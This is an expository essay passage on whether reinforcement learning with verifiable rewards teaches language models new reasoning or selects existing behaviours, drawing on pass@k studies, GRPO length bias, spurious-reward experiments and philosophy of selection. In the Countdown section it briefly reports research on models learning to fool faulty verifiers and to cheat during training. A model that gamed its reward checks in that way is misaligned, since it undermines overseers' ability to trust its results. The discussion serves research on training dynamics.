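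Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a stricter version of the test, counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. A separate language model judged each chain of thought several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by a variant of GRPO. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in the earlier study. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The two models differed little on two easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

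This is good evidence that some of what RLVR removes is guessing rather than ability. But it depends on the judge, a reasoning model that might be more lenient towards solutions written in its own style. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand but could not check them all.

Programming is a useful comparison because a program seldom passes a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing as in mathematics, whereas Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept its lead over its starting model on most versions of the LiveCodeBench test. The two studies used different models and training procedures, so both results could be right.

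Wen and colleagues also explain how a verifier that checks only answers can favour correct reasoning. Let p be the share of responses with correct reasoning, α the probability that correct reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the same probability for incorrect reasoning. In a large GRPO group, a response with correct reasoning has an average advantage of

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The average advantage for incorrect reasoning is −p(α − β) / σ. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, these come to +1.46 and −0.36. Correct reasoning spreads whenever α is greater than β, because it then earns more than the average response.

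GRPO stops favouring sound reasoning when every answer in a group is correct, because all the scores are then equal. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model came to answer most of the training questions correctly almost every time. For the typical question of this kind, the judge still found errors in the reasoning of about 30 per cent of the correct answers, which GRPO could no longer reduce.

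### Longer training

Other researchers have suggested that earlier experiments stopped too soon. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced ProRL, which runs GRPO for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. It keeps the responses varied through several measures, such as a KL penalty whose reference model is periodically replaced by a newer one. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

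Wu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ProRL, tested this claim question by question. They gave a starting model and its RLVR-trained version the same large number of attempts at each question (4,096 or 8,192 for most of the mathematics), then counted how many questions both models solved, only one solved, and neither solved.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by trained model | Only by starting model | By neither |
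|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

After training, every model solved some questions it hadn't solved before, but it lost more questions than it gained. Some gains and losses would occur even if training had changed nothing, because a model that solves a question once in k attempts on average has a 37 per cent chance of failing all k. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, whereas the second ProRL model gained 48 questions and lost 175.

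Some of the losses in mathematics may be due to fewer lucky guesses. The first ProRL model's final answers became much less varied as it became more accurate, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false successes matter when a model makes so many attempts. But most of the second model's losses were outside mathematics.

The totals also hide very large improvements on some tasks. On a difficult graph-colouring task, the ProRL model succeeded 96 per cent of the time with one attempt, and its starting model 12 per cent. Both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts, but a user who can make only a few attempts would reasonably call the improvement a new ability. On a few other puzzles, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting task, it scored 28 per cent to the starting model's 4 per cent with one attempt, but 30 per cent to the starting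 model's 40 per cent with 1,024.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, its average pass@1 on two harder sets rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. They attribute this to most updates being on problems the model can already solve. If one response in eight is correct, the estimated chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost 1. Further training can't improve pass@256 on that problem, but it can still make the responses less varied.

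They then updated the model only on problems for which all eight responses were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on both test sets, whereas training only on problems the model already solved tended to lower it. Because there were no successes to reinforce, the model trained on wrong answers alone, which depends on correct responses already having some probability.

The method they developed from this result matched or beat the base model at pass@256 on all four test sets, but by 0.4 points or less on three of them. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it scored 63.3 per cent against the base model's 53.3, a difference of three problems out of 30. It was less accurate than GRPO at pass@1. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise reports that the losses occur on problems the base model solves only with repeated attempts, and that protecting those problems during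 training prevents much of the damage. It tested only one model family.

*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how varied a model's solutions to a problem were by sampling 256 responses and grouping those with similar wording. For a 1.5B model on AIME 2025, RLVR reduced the average number of groups of wrong responses from 97.1 to 41.1, and of correct responses from 4.4 to 2.3. Training on a stronger model's solutions instead raised the number of correct groups to 14.4. RLVR after that training usually reduced the number of correct groups again, but on AIME 2024 it stayed at about 22. Solutions worded differently don't always use different methods, but the pattern is close to Sober's picture, with RLVR removing variants and instruction adding them.

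### A few decisive tokens

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, looked for the effect of RLVR in individual tokens. A base model wrote solutions to MATH problems, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, the researchers recorded which token the RLVR-trained version would have chosen after the same text. In four pairs of models, the choices differed at only about 1 to 4 per cent of positions. At those positions, the trained model's choice was usually among the base model's top few, with an average rank between 2.1 and 2.4. The paper says that it was never outside the top five, although its table gives rates of 0.01 to 0.12 per cent for such choices.

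The base model and the trained model disagreed about the next token mostly where the base model was most uncertain. The researchers then had the base model write again, replacing its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. Its accuracy rose to exactly the trained model's level, while inserting random alternatives did not help.

If both models always take their most probable token, replacing every token on which they disagree reproduces the trained model's text, so the exact match in accuracy is guaranteed. The experiment does show that only a few tokens separate a failed solution from a successful one, but those few can make the successful solution extremely rare. If the models disagree on 2 per cent of tokens, a 500-token solution contains ten disagreements. If the base model gives the required token a probability of 0.2 each time, its chance of choosing all ten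 is about one in ten million. RLVR could therefore change very few tokens, all of them already plausible, and still produce solutions that the base model would practically never write.

Akgül and colleagues conclude that RLVR selects among existing policies and that reinforcement learning may be unnecessary. They support this with a cheaper method called ReasonMaxxer. It works as follows:

1. Sample 20 responses to each of 150 problems from the base model.
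2. Keep 50 problems that have both correct and incorrect responses.
3. Find the tokens at which the base model was most uncertain.
4. Make those tokens more probable if they came from a correct response and less probable if they came from a wrong one.
5. Keep the model close to the base model everywhere else.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, ReasonMaxxer scored 50.2 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 49.6 and 43.6 for two published RLVR models. It cost about 4 dollars to train, and the researchers estimate that the other two cost about 200 and 1,200 dollars. Using only the correct responses lowered ReasonMaxxer's score to 39.8 per cent.

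This method is still sample-and-reinforce training, although Akgül and colleagues call it "RL-free". Of the five tests for selection by consequences, it fails only repetition. The result suggests that one well-targeted round of selection can achieve much of what RLVR does on these problems, not that the model improved without selection.

Some of the improvement may also come from learning to present answers correctly. Akgül and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 37.4 per cent on MATH-500 before training. Chen and colleagues, who accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, measured 64.5 per cent for the same model. The studies differed in other ways too, but a 30-point gain in score may reflect a much smaller gain in reasoning.

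### Combining known skills

New abilities are hard to identify in mathematics because nobody can list everything in a model's pretraining data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, instead used artificial skills, each of which was predicting what a certain function does to a string of letters. A model first learned the functions separately, then was trained on combinations of them with reinforcement learning.

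The model learned to predict combinations it had not practised, including chains of functions longer than any in this training. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. The ability to combine functions also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's separate skills. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach new skills by composing old ones. This is the clearest parallel to Neander's argument, since a long chain becomes likely only after selection has made its shorter parts reliable.

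Other experiments have had less success. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training a model on two mathematical skills separately strengthened each of them but seldom enabled the model to solve problems that needed both. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills was not always enough for the combined tasks.

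*Select and Improve* (2026) compares two models on problems that chain together several calculations in a finite field, a system of arithmetic with a limited set of numbers. Before reinforcement learning, one model had seen worked examples of two-part chains, and the other had seen only the separate calculations. Both then trained on chains of three to five parts. The first model improved substantially, but the second did not improve at all, although it had all the necessary skills.

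These results may differ because the models differed in how often they combined the skills before reinforcement learning began. If a model combines them once in a hundred attempts, some of those attempts will earn a reward, and selection can then make combining more common, but there is nothing to reinforce if the model never combines them. On this view, the worked examples in *Select and Improve* taught the model its first combinations, and reinforcement learning extended them to longer chains.

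The order of the problems should then also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR stays within the base model's limits for this reason, and that a curriculum can move those limits. A curriculum keeps each new problem close enough to what the model can already do that some attempts succeed. Animal trainers do the same when they shape a complicated act by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it.

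The evidence doesn't support a general rule that RLVR can only make existing reasoning more frequent. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares solutions before and after training and finds a shift among reasoning strategies. It also proves that such a shift can expand or contract the set of problems a model solves in a limited number of attempts, depending on the conditions. In the standard mathematical experiments, contraction has been more common. Expansion seems to require training problems just within the model's reach, parts that transfer between problems, and enough variety for new combinations to appear.

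### What changed inside the network

Researchers can also look for the source of an ability in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Adding a particular pattern to these numbers can change what the model writes. In 2025 Jake Ward and colleagues studied a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They found a pattern in the base model's activations that, when added to the reasoning model's, made it backtrack, meaning that it abandoned one approach and tried another. The same pattern did not make the base model backtrack. Training had apparently connected something already in the network to a new behaviour, much as birds came to fly with feathers that had first evolved for other purposes.

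Constantin Venhoff and colleagues, also in 2025, added such patterns to the activations of base models at selected points in a solution. This closed much of the accuracy gap between base models and reasoning models without changing any weights. They concluded that base models can already reason and that training teaches them when to do so. Choosing when to use a method is part of reasoning well, so on this account training still adds something important. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues linked the habits already present in a base model to how much it gained from reinforcement learning.

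Other studies measured how much of the network changed. Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning altered only a small part of a model's weights, and that training this part alone gave nearly the same model. Akgül and colleagues trained a small add-on to imitate RLVR models on 100 problems. It matched their accuracy with less than 0.5 per cent as many weights as the base model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes the distribution of a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. But a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, just as a single mutation can change the colour of an animal's coat.

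These findings complement an explanation by selection because they answer a different question. Suppose a base model has activations that distinguish consistent sums from inconsistent ones but seldom uses them when it writes, and that after RLVR they often lead it to check its answer. A study of the network could show how the activations produce the check. The history of training would show why the connection between the activations and the check became stronger, for example because responses that used it scored better than average.

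The training record and the finished network can't replace each other as evidence. Ward and colleagues' model learned by instruction, from another model's texts, but RLVR might have produced the same connection, and we couldn't tell from the finished network alone which had happened. A complete record of responses and scores would also not show which weights carry the ability to check.

### Why closed models can't settle the question

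Commercial models solve much harder problems than the small open models in these experiments, but that does not prove that RLVR creates new abilities. To attribute an ability to RLVR, researchers need to test the model from before that stage on the same problems, with the same number of attempts and the same scoring. They also need to know what else the developer did in between. The developers of closed models generally release neither the base models nor a full account of the training.

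A proof from a closed model might depend on similar proofs in its pretraining text, on solutions written by experts or another model, on RLVR, or on a search through many attempts before the user sees an answer. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1's student shows that an ability copied from a teacher can look just like one the model discovered.

Without this information, we also cannot conclude that closed models have the limits found in open ones. Most of the open experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and many trained only on a fixed set of mathematics problems. Larger models trained for longer on more varied tasks may have many more opportunities for cumulative selection. To find out, outside researchers would need versions of a model saved throughout its training and the responses it sampled. They could then check whether the first solution of a new kind appeared only after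 RLVR had made its component steps common.

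## Explaining self-checking, backtracking and longer reasoning

Saved versions of a model would also help to explain particular behaviours. During RLVR, many models start to check their work, switch approaches and write much longer responses, although a typical verifier scores only the final answer. Counting a behaviour before and after training doesn't establish that selection, the obvious explanation, made it more common, because drift, the update rule and shared weights can also do that.

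To explain self-checks by selection, we have to show that the model already produced them at some rate, that they raised its reward, and that they spread for that reason. Checks might not raise reward if they only confirm answers that were already right, and even checks that raise it slightly might spread mainly because of a quirk in the algorithm.

The check in a type B response to "What is 17 × 24?" earned no extra reward, but a check gives a response an advantage when it turns a failure into a success. Suppose a model's first attempt at a problem is right 30 per cent of the time, and a check repairs a quarter of the wrong attempts without spoiling any right ones. Checking then raises the success rate from 30 to 47.5 per cent. If first attempts are right 95 per cent of the time, the same check raises it only to 96.25 per cent. Selection for checking should therefore be strongest on problems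 that a model often gets wrong, and should fade as the model masters them.

### Reflective words in R1-Zero

Much of the interest in these behaviours began with R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked solutions. It prompted the model to reason before answering. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between the required tags, and did not grade the reasoning itself. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

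DeepSeek also counted ten words that often accompany reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". Their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. In one response, the model wrote "Wait, wait" in the middle of its algebra, called this an "aha moment" and went back over the equation.

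The responses also became much longer, which would raise the count of almost any word. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave R1-Zero and its base model 500 questions from MATH. R1-Zero's correct responses averaged 4,965 characters, about eight times the base model's 621. Reflective words may therefore have become no more frequent relative to length. This is only a possibility, because one study counted the words and the other measured length in a different set of responses.

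DeepSeek also changed the conditions during training, doubling the maximum response length at step 8,200 from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Both response length and accuracy then jumped. A response that reaches the limit before its answer gets no accuracy reward, so the higher limit made long reasoning more likely to be rewarded. Selection would produce longer responses under this new contingency. But some of the jump would have happened without any learning, because long responses could now finish. The surge in "wait" came at about the same time, so it is hard to treat it as a separate discovery.

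GRPO could still reinforce a "nearly absent" habit. At 512 responses per step, a habit that appears in one response in 10,000 would turn up about once every 20 steps. Liu and colleagues looked for such habits in several base models. They counted a response as self-reflective only if both a keyword search and a second model flagged it, because a phrase like "check again" can also describe an ordinary step in trying out numbers. Nearly all the base models sometimes produced self-reflective responses, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, which broke off one answer about Pascal's triangle with "Wait, I'm overthinking."

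Qwen2.5 models often wrote "double-check", while Llama models often wrote "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from the pretraining text. For R1-Zero, then, there is good evidence that some self-reflection existed before the verifier scored any output, but the evidence doesn't show that every later form of it did.

### Changing the supply on Countdown

Finding reflection in a base model doesn't show that RLVR needed it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this by varying the model's initial reflective behavior and keeping the reinforcement learning the same. They used the Countdown puzzle, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

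Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B were trained for 250 steps with PPO, a close relative of GRPO, using four samples per prompt. Both models started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60 per cent, and Llama at 30.

A separate model then searched the responses for four behaviours: verification of intermediate results, backtracking, subgoal setting (breaking a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before training, Qwen showed all four substantially more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than the far larger Llama-3.1-70B, whose backtracking in particular was limited. During training, verification and backtracking increased in Qwen as its accuracy rose, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

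Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone proves little. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on small sets of Countdown solutions before the reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions, and each set showed a chosen combination of the four behaviours. After priming with solutions that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had.

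Priming with empty reasoning, or with filler text as long as the real solutions, left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent, about the same as without priming, so room to write more was not enough to improve its score. Empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped producing the behaviours it had started with.

In another version, the priming solutions showed all four behaviours but reached only wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, Llama did just as well as when the solutions were correct. Priming is a form of instruction, and here it taught the model what backtracking looks like, but the model had to find correct answers through its own attempts and the verifier's scores.

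Reinforcement learning strengthened only some of the primed behaviours. After priming with all four, backtracking and verification became more common, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. But when the priming included backtracking and only one of those two declining behaviours, that behaviour persisted. It may have been useful in combination with backtracking, or it may have survived only because it accompanied backtracking.

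Late in training, Qwen also dropped some of its explicit checks, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", and instead tried one combination after another without comment until one worked. Skinner defined an operant by its effects, so by his definition this was the same operant in a different form.

Because the priming used Countdown problems, Gandhi and colleagues repeated the test with OpenWebMath, a collection of general mathematical web pages in which verification and backtracking are rare. They took pages rich in the four behaviours and pages nearly free of them, and had a model rewrite both kinds in the same format. They then trained two copies of Llama further, each on 8.3 million tokens of one kind. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on the rich pages matched Qwen, and the other improved little.

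Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours are a causal factor in self-improvement, and the evidence for this is good on Countdown. However, some improvement is possible without them, since Llama made some progress when it lacked them.

The supply of responses to reinforce can matter for unwanted behaviour too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, notes that a policy too weak to produce the response that fools a verifier can't learn to exploit it. It also cites a case in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted learning to cheat even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

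### Whether reflective responses score better

Selection also requires that a behavior have an advantage over its alternatives. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without self-reflection. In nearly half of these comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others.

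This result is weaker evidence against an advantage from reflection than it seems. The comparison keeps the question the same, but a model may reflect mainly when its reasoning has already gone wrong. Suppose responses without reflection are right 80 per cent of the time, and the model reflects only on attempts that would otherwise fail, correcting half of them. Reflective responses will then be right only 50 per cent of the time, even though reflection raised their accuracy from zero.

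The comparison also uses the finished model, whereas selection depends on the reward that reflection brought during training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reflection may have helped the model explore during that period. A better test would stop sampled responses where a check begins, finish each one both with and without the check, and score the results. Repeating this on versions of the model saved during training would show whether checks improved scores as they became more common.

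### Longer responses without better answers

DeepSeek interpreted R1-Zero's increasingly long responses as a sign of more sophisticated reasoning. Liu and colleagues found another possible cause in GRPO's objective, which divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens.

| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 100 | +1 | +0.0100 |
| Correct, long | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 |
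| Wrong, long | 400 | −1 | −0.0025 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.0100 |

The verifier gives both wrong responses the same score, but the update pushes down the probability of each token in the short one four times as hard. Long wrong responses therefore become more likely relative to short wrong ones, while among correct responses the update favors the short ones. A model that often fails can thus start to write longer responses even though the verifier never rewarded length.

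Certain gene variants in mice spread in a comparable way. They pass to far more than half of a male carrier's offspring, so they can become common without helping the mouse survive. Their advantage comes from the copying process, just as the advantage of long wrong answers comes from the update rule. If we count the update rule as part of the environment, we can say that training selected length, but not for its effect on correctness.

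Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation from GRPO and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with both methods. Responses grew longer as reward rose under both, but GRPO's kept growing after reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong responses much shorter, without lowering accuracy. Some of the growth therefore remained without these divisions, and better reasoning could still explain that part.

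*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains the bias in the same way and adds that GRPO should favour shorter responses if it trains only on correct samples and longer ones if it trains only on wrong samples. The differences in performance between these kinds of training remained with the corrected version, so the bias did not account for them.

It is uncertain how much the bias contributed to R1-Zero's longer responses. If it had been the main cause, wrong responses should have grown more than correct ones, but in Liu and colleagues' figures both grew about eightfold, with wrong responses going from 1,039 to 8,206 characters. This is only weak evidence against the bias, because shared weights could spread length from wrong answers to correct ones, and because the questions R1-Zero still got wrong were probably harder. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't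 divide by length either, but the code may differ from the published formula.

Liu and colleagues found that mismatch in PPO. Its formula has no such division, but all five open-source implementations they examined included one, including verl, the library Gandhi and colleagues used for their experiments. The bias can't by itself explain why Qwen's responses grew longer than Llama's under the same program, but it is a reason not to use response length as a measure of reasoning.

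### Rewards that arrive whatever the learner does

One can test whether a behaviour spread because of its consequences by breaking the connection between the behaviour and those consequences. In 1948 Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a hopper offered food at regular intervals, whatever the bird did. Six of the eight birds developed distinct habits. One turned anticlockwise between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner compared these habits to superstitions. Food happened to follow some movement and made it more frequent, so the bird was more likely to be making that movement when food next arrived.

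John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded what the birds did throughout the interval between feedings. Most of their pigeons came to peck as the next feeding approached, even those that had at first usually been doing something else when food arrived. Accidental reinforcement doesn't easily explain why different birds ended up doing the same thing. Pavlovian conditioning, in which expecting food makes a hungry pigeon peck, seems a better explanation.

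The two explanations suggest different results for a model trained on random rewards. If the rewards produce only drift, separate runs should develop different behaviours, as Skinner's birds did. If something in the model or the algorithm favours one behaviour, separate runs should converge on it, as Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons did.

The parallel with free food is not exact, because groups in which every response earns the same reward give GRPO no learning signal. Under GRPO, random rewards make some responses more likely and others less likely, regardless of their content.

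In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and a range of rewards, some of them unrelated to correctness. They reported the following gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
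| Agreement with an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random reward) | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three quarters of the gain from true rewards. But the result depended heavily on the model. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Chaudhry's random-reward control also lowered accuracy on counting exercises.

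Qwen2.5-Math-7B can also improve by a similar amount without any training. Liu and colleagues tested it on MATH-500 problems, and it scored 50.6 per cent with Qwen's standard prompt template, 69.0 per cent with no template, and zero with the template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original study, describes an irrelevant prompt that beat the standard one by 19.4 points.

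*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that adding one worked example to the prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score from 51.0 to 75.4 per cent. It also found that up to about a fifth of the model's responses ended in repetition, which can keep it from reaching a final answer. The model could evidently solve many more of these problems than its usual score suggested, so almost any training that led it to finish its answers, or to write in a more suitable style, could have looked like better reasoning.

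### Clipping, memorised problems and strong models

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. With ε at 0.2, a token that had probability 0.10 when the program sampled it reaches its upper limit at 0.12. If its probability has risen to 0.13, a random success no longer raises it, but a random failure still lowers it. A token that started above 0.83 can never reach its limit, because that limit is greater than 1. Over many random rewards, tokens that were already very likely therefore tend to gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones.

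Qwen2.5-Math often uses code-style reasoning, writing out a program as part of its working. If responses that do this are also more accurate, clipping can raise the score even when the rewards carry no information. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the upper clipping limit makes a model's responses less varied and the lower limit makes them more varied, so the overall effect depends on the settings.

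Another explanation is that the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested a random reward, which gave each response a 1 with probability one half, and an inverted reward, which gave a 1 only to wrong answers. On a benchmark free of leaked problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 from the first 60 per cent of each problem, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

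*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the effect inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it partly assumes the explanation it sets out to test, because it counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. Its researchers trained on data that they believe Qwen had not seen, and they also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a training signal. Clipping made the models more confident in their responses, but greater confidence alone did not improve accuracy. They suggest that stronger models can benefit from random rewards even without leaked data.

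The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, and *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) leaves the question open. All three explanations attribute the gain to what the model could already do. Qwen resembles Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons more than Skinner's in that several unrelated rewards moved it in the same direction. A strong enough tendency in the base model can evidently override the drift that Rad and colleagues predicted for uninformative rewards.

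If self-checks become more common under a true reward, we still need to know whether they would have done so under an uninformative one. Operant researchers use a "yoked" control, a second animal that is fed whenever the first one earns food. Both eat at the same times, but only the first animal's behaviour affects when food arrives. With GRPO, a program could shuffle the scores within each group of responses. The model would receive the same set of advantages, and clipping would work the same way, but a response's score would no longer depend on its content. Only the difference between the two runs in how often the model checks its work would count as evidence of selection by the verifier.

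True rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 7.7 points more than random rewards did. This difference is a rough estimate of how much it helped to make reward depend on correctness, because the random and true rewards differed in their number of successes, and the effect of that dependence may not simply add to the effect of random reward.

### A phrase that accompanies correct answers

Even a shuffled control would not show which property of a successful response made it succeed. Elliott Sober illustrates the relevant distinction, between "selection of" and "selection for", with a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of them are green. There is selection *of* green balls, but only because they are small, so the selection is *for* small size.

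In an invented example, a model sometimes writes out the partial products of a multiplication, and sometimes begins with "Let me be careful".

| Response | Probability | Chance of being correct | Probability after exact filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial products, with the phrase | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Partial products, without the phrase | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| No partial products, with the phrase | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
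| Neither | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.36 |

Training raises the share of responses containing the phrase from 24 to 52 per cent. Before training, responses with the phrase are correct 43 per cent of the time, and those without it only 13 per cent. But the phrase makes no difference to accuracy among responses that use the same method, which a count of phrases alone would not show. Training selected responses for their partial products, and the phrase spread because it appeared more often in responses that had them.

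This conclusion assumes that the phrase doesn't affect the choice of method, but in a language model it might. "Let me be careful" could lead the model to write out partial products and so contribute to success. The table is the same whether or not the phrase has this effect, so no amount of counting can show whether it does.

An experiment could test whether the phrase itself affects accuracy by inserting it at the start of every response and letting the untrained model continue. If the phrase has no effect, accuracy stays at the overall average of 20 per cent. If it leads the model to use partial products as often as the two occur together in the table, accuracy rises to 43 per cent. Preventing the model from writing the phrase would leave accuracy at 20 per cent in the first case and lower it to 13 per cent in the second. The same experiment would work for "wait" in R1-Zero's responses.

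### Traits that always occur together

In that example, some responses had the phrase without the method or the method without the phrase. If the two always occurred together, every score for one would also be a score for the other. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that selection cannot then favour either trait over the other. If all the small dark moving things in a frog's pond are flies, for instance, "it snaps at flies" and "it snaps at small dark moving things" both fit every meal the frog eats.

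*What Darwin Got Wrong* mainly criticizes Darwin, but it treats natural selection and Skinner's operant conditioning as virtually identical theories. Each starts from a distribution of traits and uses facts about the environment to derive the next distribution. Each is also "local", meaning that only events that actually happen can affect the result. If a frog never meets a lead pellet, what it would have done with one has no effect on how many flies it catches. RLVR is local too, since an update uses only the responses that the model sampled and their scores. Developers may hope to reinforce careful reasoning rather than careful phrasing, but their hopes don't affect the update.

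An obvious reply is that an experimenter can separate the traits by offering the frog pellets or deleting the phrase from responses. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini can answer that nature performs no such experiments, so this is only a way for us to find something out, not an account of what selection itself did. Sober responded that "selection for" is a claim about causes. A heart always makes a noise as it pumps, but only the pumping carries oxygen round the body, and this was true before anyone experimented on hearts. A claim about selection for a trait requires only that the trait made the difference, and the experiment reveals whether it did.

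Sober seems right about causes, but part of the objection still holds. When two descriptions fit everything a learner did in training, its history may not determine what it will do in situations where they predict different behavior. Knowing what earned the CoinRun agent its reward was not enough to predict whether it had learned to go to the coin or to go right. To find out which description fits a language model, researchers have to test it on prompts where the two predict different responses.

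### What a self-check is for

Claims about function depend on the same distinction. Larry Wright proposed an account in 1973, later developed by Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, in which a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection preserved it. The heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived, and the noise it makes is a by-product. In this sense, a model's self-checks have the function of catching errors only if they spread, or at least persisted, during training because they caught errors.

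The evidence supports such a claim fairly well for backtracking on Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues used priming to change how often models backtracked before reinforcement learning, and found that improvement followed. Reinforcement learning then strengthened backtracking, while other behaviours from the same priming declined. A run with shuffled scores would make the case stronger. There is evidence that R1-Zero's reflective words were available to be reinforced, but nobody has shown that they had an advantage while they were spreading. Any that spread only because GRPO penalised long failures less would have no function of this kind.

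Robert Cummins proposed a different account in 1975, in which a trait's function is what it now contributes to some capacity of a larger system. On this account, we can test whether self-checking has a function in the finished model without knowing how it arose. If preventing the model from checking its work lowers its accuracy, the checks contribute to solving problems.

The same behaviour can have a function on one account but not on the other. If a model learned to check its work by imitating another model's solutions, its checks may catch errors and so have a function in Cummins's sense, even though training never rewarded any of its own checks. Conversely, checks may have spread early in RLVR because they corrected mistakes, but do almost nothing once the model rarely makes any.

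Neither account implies that a model checks its work because it wants to be right. Both can be true even if most checks find no errors, just as most sperm never fertilise an egg.

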